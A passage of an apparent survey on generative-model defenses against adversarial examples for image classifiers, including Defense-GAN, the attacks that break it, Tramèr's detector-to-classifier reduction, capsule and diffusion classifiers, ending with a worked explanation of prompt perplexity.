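and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. The defender can also reject $x$ if the remaining error exceeds a threshold. The classifier therefore sees only generated images, and the attacker's noise reaches it only if the generator can reproduce that noise.

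The search runs gradient descent from several random starting codes and keeps the best result. The table gives accuracy on MNIST for searches of different lengths, each from ten starting codes. The attacker computed the one-step attack on a substitute classifier and changed each pixel by up to 0.3.

| Search steps | Normal digits | Attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
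| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

A longer search keeps improving the copies of normal digits, but after a few hundred steps it also starts to copy some of the attacker's noise. This shows that the generator can produce images that contain part of an attack.

In their white-box tests, Samangouei and colleagues used 200 search steps and gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, including the random starting codes. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, four MNIST classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy, compared with less than 4% when MagNet's reformer defended them. To get a gradient, the attacker had to differentiate through all 200 steps. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this becomes computationally impractical for long searches and counted it as a strength of the defense.

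Athalye and colleagues pointed out that the attack misled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time, although it had no limit on distortion and could in principle have turned every digit into a different one. They suspected that differentiating through the search had produced useless gradients.

### Searching only among generated images

Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by optimizing the code instead of the pixels:

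$$\text{minimize } \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong label. The attacker starts from the code whose image is closest to the original digit. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so 50,000 steps take less than a minute per image. The attack succeeded on every digit. The average L2 distortion was about 2.1, or 1.46 times the distortion needed to fool the undefended classifier.

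Every image this attack produces is $G(z)$ for some $z$, so its distance to the nearest generated image is zero. A perfect search over $z$ would return the image unchanged, with zero reconstruction error, so no rejection threshold, however low, would catch it.

In the plane from the MagNet example, normal inputs lie on the horizontal axis. Suppose they are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, and the classifier wrongly labels those between 0.50 and 0.52 as negative, so it is 99% accurate on normal inputs. An attacker who moves $(0.45, 0)$ to $(0.51, 0)$ stays on the axis, so the reconstruction error is zero and the reformer changes nothing. The classifier labels the input negative, although the correct label is still positive. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.1 can do this from any starting point between 0.40 and 0.62, which covers 11% of the normal inputs. Even with a perfect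 autoencoder, the defense still depends on the classifier being correct on normal data, and the attacker can search for inputs where it is wrong.

But the attack failed against the real Defense-GAN. Gradient descent rarely finds the exact code of a generated image, so the defense replaced the attacker's image with a slightly different one, and the classifier usually recovered the right label. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran a second attack, which treated the defense's gradient descent search as the identity when computing gradients, as they had done with PixelDefend. This reduced accuracy to 55% at an L2 distortion of up to 4.0, which they give as 0.0051 per pixel. They considered this a partial break, whereas they broke six other defenses completely.

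Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, which they revised in 2019, closed this gap. They kept the search among generated images but looked for one that would still fool the classifier after a small random shift:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\mathcal{L}\left(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right] \quad \text{with } \|G(z) - x\|_2 \le 4.0$$

In this formula $\tau$ is Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ sets the length of the shift, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the amount by which the largest logit of a wrong class exceeds the correct one. At every step they averaged over 100 random shifts, which stand in for the errors of the defender's search. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% with the settings Athalye and colleagues used (20,000 search steps) and to 5% with the original 200 steps. The 55% came from the imprecision of the search. This imprecision acts like the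 random noise in other defenses, and the same kind of averaging defeats it.

Jalal and colleagues do not report whether the rejection threshold would have caught these images, but it probably would not have. The reconstruction error of a generated image comes entirely from the imprecise search. A genuine digit has that error too, plus error from whatever the generator cannot reproduce, so a threshold that accepts genuine digits should also accept the attacker's images.

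### Testing the manifold argument

The argument for all these defenses has four premises: normal inputs lie near a low-dimensional manifold that a generative model can learn, adversarial inputs lie off that manifold, moving an adversarial input to the nearest point on the manifold undoes the attack, and the classifier classifies inputs on the manifold correctly.

How well a model can learn the manifold depends on the data. GANs cover MNIST well, as the 99.6% accuracy on reconstructed digits shows. The evidence is weaker for photographs. Samangouei and colleagues did not argue that Defense-GAN works on CIFAR-10, and Jalal and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a good generative model. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) trained generative models on photographs of faces, and most of the adversarial faces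 they made with them did not look realistic.

Whether adversarial inputs lie off the manifold depends on how the attacker makes them. Stutz and colleagues tested this on images whose manifold they knew exactly, because a program had drawn them. The images showed the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked a classifier with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and then searched for the closest image that the program could draw. This was almost always the original image, so the altered image was as far from the manifold as it was from the original, and the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. They found the same for handwritten characters, although there they could only approximate the manifold with a flat surface through the 50 nearest training images.

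This is good evidence for ordinary attacks, which look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Few of the hundreds of directions in pixel space run along the manifold, so the smallest change is unlikely to follow it. But an attack can be restricted to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues changed each entry of an image's latent code by up to 0.3 and decoded the result with a generative model trained only on that image's class, which should keep the correct label the same. The attack found images that fooled the classifier, such as an 8 without its tail. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually required larger pixel changes. Such images also exist for Defense-GAN.

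In the letter experiment, moving an input to the nearest point on the manifold nearly always undid an ordinary attack by recovering the original, but the search kept the font and letter fixed at their true values. A defender who does not know the letter would have to search over all ten, and the nearest image might then be a different letter. Defense-GAN does search over all classes, and the table of search lengths shows that a more thorough search can bring back some of the noise.

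The premise that the classifier is right about inputs on the manifold is the weakest of the four. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a task whose manifold is known exactly. The classifier has to decide which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. After training on 50 million points, a small network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then ran PGD, putting the point back on its sphere after each step so that the correct label could not change. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

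They proved that this is unavoidable in high dimensions unless the error rate is practically zero. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

whatever the classifier is. The bound describes the best case for a defender, in which all the errors lie in a single cap around one pole. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap containing 1% of it reaches almost that far. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% puts errors within about 0.10 of a typical point. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million only raises this to 0.23. On an ordinary circle, by contrast, 1% of the points can form one short arc, and the average distance to it is about 1.27.

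Real data are less extreme than the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set that contained 1% of MNIST digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the others, but the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of only 1.3. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, which leaves room for a classifier to become more robust without becoming more accurate. The sphere therefore shows that a known manifold and an excellent classifier are not enough for robustness in general, but its bound does not apply to images.

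When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new normal data. Meng and Chen's definition would also count them as ordinary errors. An attacker who wants a wrong label can still use them.

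### Natural images that fool classifiers

An attacker can fool a classifier without altering an image, by finding a photograph that the classifier already gets wrong. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) call such a photograph a natural adversarial sample, and note that many defenses do nothing against it because it contains no perturbation to remove. Different classifiers often misclassify the same photograph, probably because they learned the same shortcuts. For example, a classifier that recognizes sharks partly by the surrounding ocean may mislabel a shark lying on sand.

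Collins and colleagues produce such images by steering a diffusion model toward pictures that combine features of the true class and a wrong one. This makes the images transfer well between classifiers, but may also make their correct labels less certain. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) describes a search among generated images that needs only the classifier's responses, not its parameters, with a budget of 650 queries per experiment. The search found misclassified MNIST and CIFAR images that show little or nothing of the wrong class.

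Images from a generative model can still be abnormal. Collins and colleagues observed that steering a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier's gradient often just adds a small adversarial perturbation to the image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that searches a generative model's latent space. In its user study, eight participants judged the attack's images unmodified in only 19% of trials, compared with 91.5% for clean images. A detector might catch attacks like these. The attacks on Defense-GAN are stronger evidence, because the defender and the attacker use the same generator.

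### Training the classifier on the manifold

A defender can try to improve the classifier's accuracy on generated images if that is the weak point. Jalal and colleagues start from the triangle inequality. Suppose a real image is within $\eta$ of some generated image, and the defense accepts an altered version only if it too is within $\eta$ of a generated image. If the attacker moved the real image by at most $\varepsilon$, the two generated images are at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart. A classifier that gives the same label to every pair of generated images within that distance therefore cannot be fooled in this way.

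They search the latent space for pairs that violate this condition and train the classifier on them, alternating with ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, this raised accuracy under PGD at an L2 distortion of 1.5 from 89.9% with Mądry's method alone to 96.3%. On photographs of faces, an ordinary classifier gave different labels (man or woman) to the two images in 57% of the valid pairs they found. After training on such pairs, the figure was 22%. The generative model supplies training examples here, and the classifier itself has to be robust.

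### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

A defender could try only to reject altered inputs instead of labeling them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time does not matter, a defense that does this for alterations up to a given distance can be turned into one that labels inputs correctly for alterations up to half that distance.

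A detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches for an input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

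Suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search will find an accepted input, because the detector accepts $x$ itself, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any accepted input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be correct. The classifier therefore correctly labels every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. In effect, it purifies a rejected input by replacing it with a nearby accepted one, much as Defense-GAN replaces an input with a nearby generated image.

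Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of one the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects normal inputs that are this close to the classifier's decision boundary.

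The search over all nearby inputs is usually infeasible for a neural network, so the construction is not a practical defense. Tramèr used it to check published results. He estimated the accuracy that each of 14 detectors implied at distance $\varepsilon$ and compared it with that of the best adversarially trained classifiers at $\varepsilon/2$. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the false positives, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%, which can only underestimate the accuracy. The table shows four of the results.

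| Detector | Implied accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, MNIST | 98% at L-infinity 0.5 | 94% |
| Xu and colleagues, ImageNet | 67% at L2 1.0 | 54% |
| A 2019 detector, CIFAR-10 | 75% at L2 2.9 | 30% |
| A 2021 detector, CIFAR-10 | 56% at L2 4.0 | 10% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier would have been more robust than any known one, although none of the papers claimed such an advance. Tramèr thinks the attacks used to test these detectors were more likely too weak than that the detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. The 2021 detector's test on MNIST allowed an L2 distortion of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so a competent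 attacker could simply have replaced the digit.

The same check applies to newer detectors. EPS-AD, a 2023 diffusion-score detector, had an AUC of 1.000 on ImageNet against several attacks that changed each color value by up to 4/255. If it separated normal from adversarial inputs that well under every possible attack of this size, a defender could build a classifier that labels photographs altered by up to 2/255 about as accurately as normal ones. The adversarially trained classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 55% accuracy at 1/255 and 30% at 5/255. EPS-AD's AUC is therefore better read as a result about the attacks tested than about all attacks of that size.

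The best MNIST classifier in Tramèr's comparison kept 72% accuracy at an L2 distortion of 2.1 and 0% at 4.45. Defense-GAN's 3% at 4.0 is therefore not as bad as it sounds, since an adversarially trained classifier would probably do little better there. Tramèr's figures also cast doubt on the 95.2% that Jalal and colleagues report for their classifier at 2.5. Either Tramèr overlooked a much better classifier, or PGD with 40 or 100 steps overestimated this one's robustness.

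Results with mathematical guarantees, which no stronger attack can overturn, agree closely with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) found the same factor of two for classifiers that can see the test inputs before settling on their labels. When such a classifier could reject inputs, its robust accuracy at a distortion of 0.6 was 96.2% of its robust accuracy at 0.3 without rejection.

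Tramèr's measure does not penalize rejecting an altered input, even one that has barely changed. An attacker who only wants a road sign ignored would be satisfied with a rejection. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore adds a penalty for rejections that an attacker causes.

The reduction does not prove that a detector with implausibly strong results is broken, because a slow classifier might achieve robustness that no fast one can. Tramèr doubts this, since research suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data. His proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that place a patch on part of an image. It covers only detectors that are supposed to withstand every input within a given distance. It does not apply to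 a detector with gaps that attackers cannot find, which is the most Meng and Chen had claimed for MagNet.

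## Checking an input against its predicted class

MagNet, the likelihood tests and Defense-GAN check whether an input looks like normal data of any class. An attacker can pass such a check with a normal image that the classifier mislabels. A stricter check compares the input with its predicted class. For example, if an attacker gets a 7 labeled as a 3, the defender reconstructs it with a model trained only on 3s, and the result should look quite different from the input.

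In the example in the plane, the classifier wrongly labels inputs between 0.50 and 0.52 as negative. A model of all normal data copies $(0.51, 0)$ perfectly, so the error is 0. A model of the negative inputs alone can produce only points between $-1$ and $0$, so its closest copy is $(0, 0)$ and the error is 0.51. Mistakes near the true boundary would still go undetected. For example, if the classifier labeled $(0.05, 0)$ negative, the error would be only 0.05.

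The check works only if the model of each class cannot also produce images of the other classes. Researchers have nearly achieved this for handwritten digits, but it is much harder for photographs.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, dropped the separate classifier altogether. Defenses that repair an image, they argue, then hand it to a classifier that is as vulnerable as before. They built a generative classifier instead, which has a model of the images in each class and uses Bayes' rule to choose a label:

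$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

They trained one VAE per digit. A VAE normally uses its encoder to find the code for an image, but an attacker could fool the encoder, so they search for the code directly. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes and then runs 50 steps of gradient descent from the best one. The score of class $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \text{penalty}(z) \right]$$

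where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the model of class $c$ generates from code $z$, $\sigma$ is a fixed width, and the penalty grows as the code becomes more unusual. The class with the highest score wins. Schott and colleagues call the method analysis by synthesis (ABS), because it recognizes a digit by trying to produce it.

The score also gives a guarantee, which is easiest to see without the penalty. Let $d_y$ be the distance from the input to the closest image that the model of the correct class can produce, and $d_c$ the same distance for a wrong class. Moving the input by $\varepsilon$ changes each distance by at most $\varepsilon$, so the label cannot change while

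$$\varepsilon < \frac{d_c - d_y}{2}$$

With $d_y = 2$ and $d_c = 4$, no change with an L2 norm below 1 can succeed. Including the penalty, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on MNIST. This assumes that the search finds the closest image each wrong class can produce. They think it nearly always does, because the space of codes is small and smooth.

They then ran many attacks on each digit and counted the defense as failing on that digit if any attack succeeded. One attack, designed for this defense, moves the image step by step toward the best reconstruction from the most likely wrong class. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

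| Model | Normal digits | L2 up to 1.5 | L-infinity up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Mądry's adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS is by far the best model against L2 changes, but it does almost as badly as an ordinary network against L-infinity changes, probably because its score measures L2 distance. A change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 8.4, far more than the model can tolerate. Rounding the pixels fixes most of this, but it also raises an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so much of the gain comes from MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels and not from the generative models.

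The search leaves ABS without a usable gradient, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge may have given it an unfair advantage. Their attacks relied on estimated gradients, on transfer from other models, or on the labels alone. The median distortion that defeated ABS was 2.3, while the average distortion it was guaranteed to withstand was 0.69, so a better attack could succeed at a distortion between the two. The successful images tended to look like something between two digits, as one would expect if the models had learned what digits look like.

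The method has not worked beyond digits. A preliminary test on CIFAR-10 gave only 54% accuracy on normal images.

### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built a cheaper generative classifier. Their most robust version, called GBZ, assumes that a hidden code $z$ gives rise to both the image and its label:

$$p(x, z, y) = p(z)\, p(y \mid z)\, p(x \mid z)$$

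To score a candidate class, an encoder takes the image and the class and generates ten random codes. One decoder reconstructs the image from each code, and another predicts a label from the code. The score combines four terms: the reconstruction error, the label decoder's loss on the candidate class, and the code's log probabilities under the prior and under the encoder's distribution.

Li and colleagues added three rules for rejecting inputs. The first rejects an image whose overall likelihood $p(x)$ is low. The second rejects an image whose joint likelihood with the predicted class, $p(x, y)$, is low. The third rejects an image if the classifier's output probabilities differ too much from its average output for the predicted class. They set the thresholds so that each rule rejects 5% of normal training images.

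On MNIST, the projected gradient attack at an L-infinity distortion of 0.3 left GBZ with 29.7% accuracy and the three other generative versions with 2% to 7%. On CIFAR-10, two of the versions classified fewer than half of the normal images correctly, so Li and colleagues tested the two-class task of telling airplanes from frogs. They also tested a hybrid on all ten classes. It models the inner features of an ordinary pretrained classifier instead of pixels, and it classified about 90% of normal images correctly.

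They also attacked the classifier and detector together, with a weight $\lambda$ on evading the detector. They concluded that an attacker cannot fool both at once, because evading the detector makes the attack fool the classifier less often. The next table shows their figures for GBZ on MNIST at a distortion of 0.2, with the joint-likelihood rule. The last column is the share of digits that fooled the classifier times the share of those that the detector missed.

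| Weight λ | Classifier accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

The trade-off exists, but at the best of the four weights the attack still fooled the classifier and the detector at once on more than a fifth of the digits.

### The 2020 attack on deep Bayes classifiers

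Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later made a much stronger attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, nearly all of which had already faced some adaptive attack. For GBZ they used the original code and models, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the model was the hybrid.

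A few standard attacks had little effect, but plain random noise, tried thousands of times per image, cut accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The classifier's own randomness caused the drop. It uses ten random codes to score each class, which makes the scores so noisy that the model mislabels an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit the same image until the model mislabels it.

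They then compared the four terms of the score and found that only the label decoder's loss differed much between classes. Their attack therefore ran projected gradient descent on that loss alone, averaging over 100 codes instead of 10 so that its images would still work despite the defender's random draw. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. Li and colleagues' own attack had left accuracy at about 30% on MNIST, and they had been unable to bring it to zero on CIFAR-10 even with changes of 25/255.

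The structure of GBZ makes this result less surprising. Its image decoder receives the code but not the class, so it can often reconstruct an image about equally well from the codes proposed for any class. The label decoder, an ordinary classifier that works on codes, then determines the label. Although GBZ is mathematically a generative classifier, its label decoder determined nearly all of its predictions. ABS has no such component because it uses a separate image generator for each digit.

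Tramèr and colleagues tested the detector's rule based on output probabilities, which had performed best. It caught 20% of these adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack had not tried to evade it. For CIFAR-10, they then altered each image until its inner features matched those of a normal image of another class. Everything the defense computes depends on those features, so it treats the altered image like a normal image of the wrong class. These images fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, the images succeeded with 90% probability, and every time once the random draws were fixed.

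Tramèr and colleagues left open whether these attacks also work against ABS. One of them, Wieland Brendel, had also worked on ABS. The evidence for the robustness of ABS on MNIST is therefore its developers' own tests and the guarantee.

### Why likelihood says so little about the class

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, investigated why the approach works on MNIST and fails on photographs. They trained versions of Glow, the invertible network from the likelihood experiments, with a separate Gaussian for each class. Ordinary likelihood training gave 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 84% but slightly worsened the likelihood.

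A generative model takes about 10,000 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to can save at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ of them. Training a model only for likelihood therefore barely rewards it for learning the classes.

The same imbalance undermines detection. For a model to be 99.999% sure of the correct class, its likelihood for that class needs to exceed its likelihood for each other class by only about 20 bits. Likelihoods differ between photographs by far more than that, so a photograph of a cat with the label "dog" has a joint likelihood well within the normal range, and a threshold will accept it. Classification compares the classes for a single image, so most of the 10,000 bits cancel, but they don't cancel for a detector with a fixed threshold.

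Fetaya and colleagues then attacked both the classifier and a likelihood threshold. The Carlini-Wagner attack, modified to evade the threshold, succeeded on 14% to 17% of digits and 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The boundary attack starts from a normal image of another class and moves toward the original while keeping the wrong label, using only the model's decisions. It failed on every digit but succeeded on every photograph, with an L2 distortion of only 0.13. The Carlini-Wagner attack alone would have made the photographs look better defended than the digits. The threshold for photographs failed even though it was far too strict for practical use, rejecting 21% of normal photographs.

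To see why, they blended pairs of images from different classes and measured the likelihood along the way. Between two digits, the likelihood drops sharply, and every blend passed the threshold in only 0.5% of pairs. Between two photographs, it rises slightly on average, and every blend passed. Blending lowers contrast, which probably explains part of the rise, since Nalisnick and colleagues had found that reducing contrast raises likelihood. On photographs, the boundary attack can therefore move from one class to another through images that all pass the threshold.

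A further experiment rules out the difficulty of the classification task as the cause. When gray CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but the blended images now passed the check, as they had on CIFAR-10. The cause is the amount of detail in an image that is unrelated to its class.

The sphere experiment by Gilmer and colleagues left open the possibility that a model would also assign a low likelihood to the points it misclassifies, which would let a detector catch them. Fetaya and colleagues prove with a counterexample that this does not always happen, even when the model is almost perfect. Suppose inputs have 3,072 dimensions. Class A lies almost entirely in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.01, but one in a million of its points is inside radius 1. Class B lies almost entirely between radius 2 and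 3, but one in a billion of its points is inside radius 1. The model's distribution is exact for B, but for A it is uniform over the whole ball of radius 1.01.

In so many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the model is almost right about A too. But it places only about one A point in 20 trillion inside radius 1. Under the model, B is therefore almost 20,000 times more likely than A there, when A is in fact 1,000 times more likely. An attacker can move nearly any A point inward by at most 0.01, and the model will label it B with great confidence. This works on nearly half of all the data, and because the move raises the likelihood, no minimum-likelihood threshold will catch it.

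### Reconstructing from the winning capsule

A defender can also keep the classifier and reconstruct the input from the classifier's output for the predicted class. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) does this with capsule networks, in which groups of units called capsules output vectors. The length of a class's vector indicates how confident the network is in that class, and its direction describes details such as the slant of a digit. A second network learns to reconstruct the image from the correct class's vector. At test time it uses the predicted class's vector, and the detector flags the input if its L2 distance to the reconstruction exceeds a threshold that 95% of normal validation images fall below.

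Frosst and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat the detector by having the attack minimize the reconstruction distance as well. They also noticed that many of the resulting images had changed visibly and resembled the target class.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) measured this attack more carefully in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Each step of the attack first moves the image toward a wrong target label, then reduces the reconstruction error. They report the share of all attempts that reach the target label and escape detection, which is a better measure than the detection rate alone. The table gives this share for three networks of the same size.

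| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsules, reconstruction from the winning class | 33.7% | 29.8% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary, reconstruction from the winning class | 68.1% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| Ordinary, reconstruction from all classes | 71.2% | 88.4% | 99.3% |

The undetected rate for standard projected gradient attacks on MNIST was 0% on all three networks. Reconstructing from the predicted class alone improves an ordinary network by only one to four points, so most of the capsule network's advantage must come from something else.

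In a capsule network, lower capsules vote for the classes, and an iterative procedure called routing decides how much each vote counts. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) conjecture that routing obscures the gradient, a plausible explanation for why these networks keep more accuracy under ordinary attacks. Their attack bypasses routing by targeting the plain average of the votes. On CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, a capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy against the ordinary attack and 4.83% against this one, while a comparable ordinary network had 0%. With an added term for the reconstruction error, the attack also got past the detector.

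### Attacks that become real examples of the target

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense meant to force attackers to produce images that resemble the target class. If people would label an image that fools the network the same way the network does, the attacker has produced a real example of the target class, not an adversarial one. The paper calls such an attack deflected.

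One defense trains a capsule network to give the reconstruction from the winning capsule the same label as the input, and combines three detectors. The first flags an input if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The second flags it if another class's capsule reconstructs it better than the winning one. The third flags it if the network labels the reconstruction differently from the input. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, an attack designed to evade all three detectors succeeded undetected in 28.9% of attempts. Two earlier detectors had missed about 98% of the adaptive attacks designed against them.

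The figure is plausible but unremarkable. About 59% remains after subtracting the false positives, the undetected attacks and the 7.4% of normal images that the network mislabels. Adversarially trained classifiers have reached 65% at the same distortion without rejecting any inputs. The capsule figure also covers only attacks aimed at a chosen class, which are harder to carry out.

To test the deflection claim, Qin and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 1,500 SVHN images, with five people labeling each image. The attacks had changed each color value by up to 16/255. People gave the attacker's target label to about 70% of the gray-box attack images that fooled the network and passed the detectors, compared with 14.3% of the images that fooled an ordinary network. The share was lower for white-box attacks, which are the harder test. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues showed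 one hand-picked example per class, with changes of up to 25/255, and conceded that such images do not reliably resemble the target.

Support for deflection therefore comes from one human study on house numbers. Gu and colleagues attacked the earlier single-threshold detector, not this network. Their method might add little here because the SVHN network uses only one round of routing, which averages the votes if they start with equal weights.

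### Conditional generators and diffusion classifiers

The capsule detectors measure the L2 distance between the input and its reconstruction. In both their papers, Frosst, Qin and their colleagues doubt that this will work on complex photographs, where two pictures of the same thing can have very different pixels. ContraNet, a detector that *MixDefense* (2021) describes, uses a learned measure of similarity instead. A conditional generator receives the input and the classifier's label and produces an image that fits both. A second network, trained to judge similarity, then compares this image with the input. The method should work best against the subtlest attacks, because the less an attacker changes an image, the more clearly it conflicts with its wrong label. But an attacker who knows the defense can optimize against the similarity network, just as attackers did against the capsule reconstruction.

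Diffusion models can serve as generative classifiers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add known noise $\epsilon$ to an image and have the model predict that noise, once for each candidate class. The class with the smallest prediction error wins:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-e_y)}{\sum_k \exp(-e_k)}, \qquad e_y = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\left[ w_t \, \| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \|_2^2 \right]$$

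Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) argues that such a classifier can also be provably robust, and writes the error as the distance between the image and its denoised copy. This distance is a reconstruction error like MagNet's, but averaged over many noise levels and computed separately for each class.

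Chen, Dong and colleagues also purify each image before classifying it, by moving it toward higher likelihood. Without adversarial training, their method kept 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, 4.77 points more than the best adversarially trained classifier at the time. It led by more than 30 points against types of attack that such classifiers had not seen in training.

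There are some reasons to take the 75.67% result seriously. The researchers attacked with both exact and approximate gradients, and found that the gradients varied little from one random draw to the next. Their attack also lowered DiffPure's result from 71.29% to 44.53%, close to what other researchers found, so they were capable of breaking a diffusion defense. However, they were measuring their own defense, and low variance does not rule out the kind of numerical errors that had made DiffPure look more robust than it was.

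Their theoretical argument is weaker. They derive the best possible diffusion model for a set of labeled images and show that its classifier picks the class whose images lie closest to the input, which would make it robust. But the set includes the test images with their correct labels, so a slightly altered test image still lies next to its stored original. The theorem doesn't cover real diffusion models, which have to classify images they have never seen.

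## The same tests on text prompts and AI-generated images

Likelihood and reconstruction error also have uses beyond protecting image classifiers. Operators of language models compute the likelihood of a prompt to detect attacks, as PixelDefend does with images. Detectors of AI-generated images reverse MagNet's rule and treat a low reconstruction error as evidence that an image is generated.

### Perplexity

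A language model computes the likelihood of a text as PixelCNN does that of an image, with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of pixel values. The likelihood shrinks with every added token, so researchers compare texts of different lengths by their perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

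Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61, 2.30 and 4.61, which average 2.30, so the perplexity is $e^{2.30} = 10$. On average, the text is as hard to predict as one in which each token is picked at random from ten options. If a nonsense token with a probability of one in a million replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to 100. In a text of 20 tokens, the same replacement multiplies the perplexity by only 1.6, because the average includes more tokens. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over short windows.

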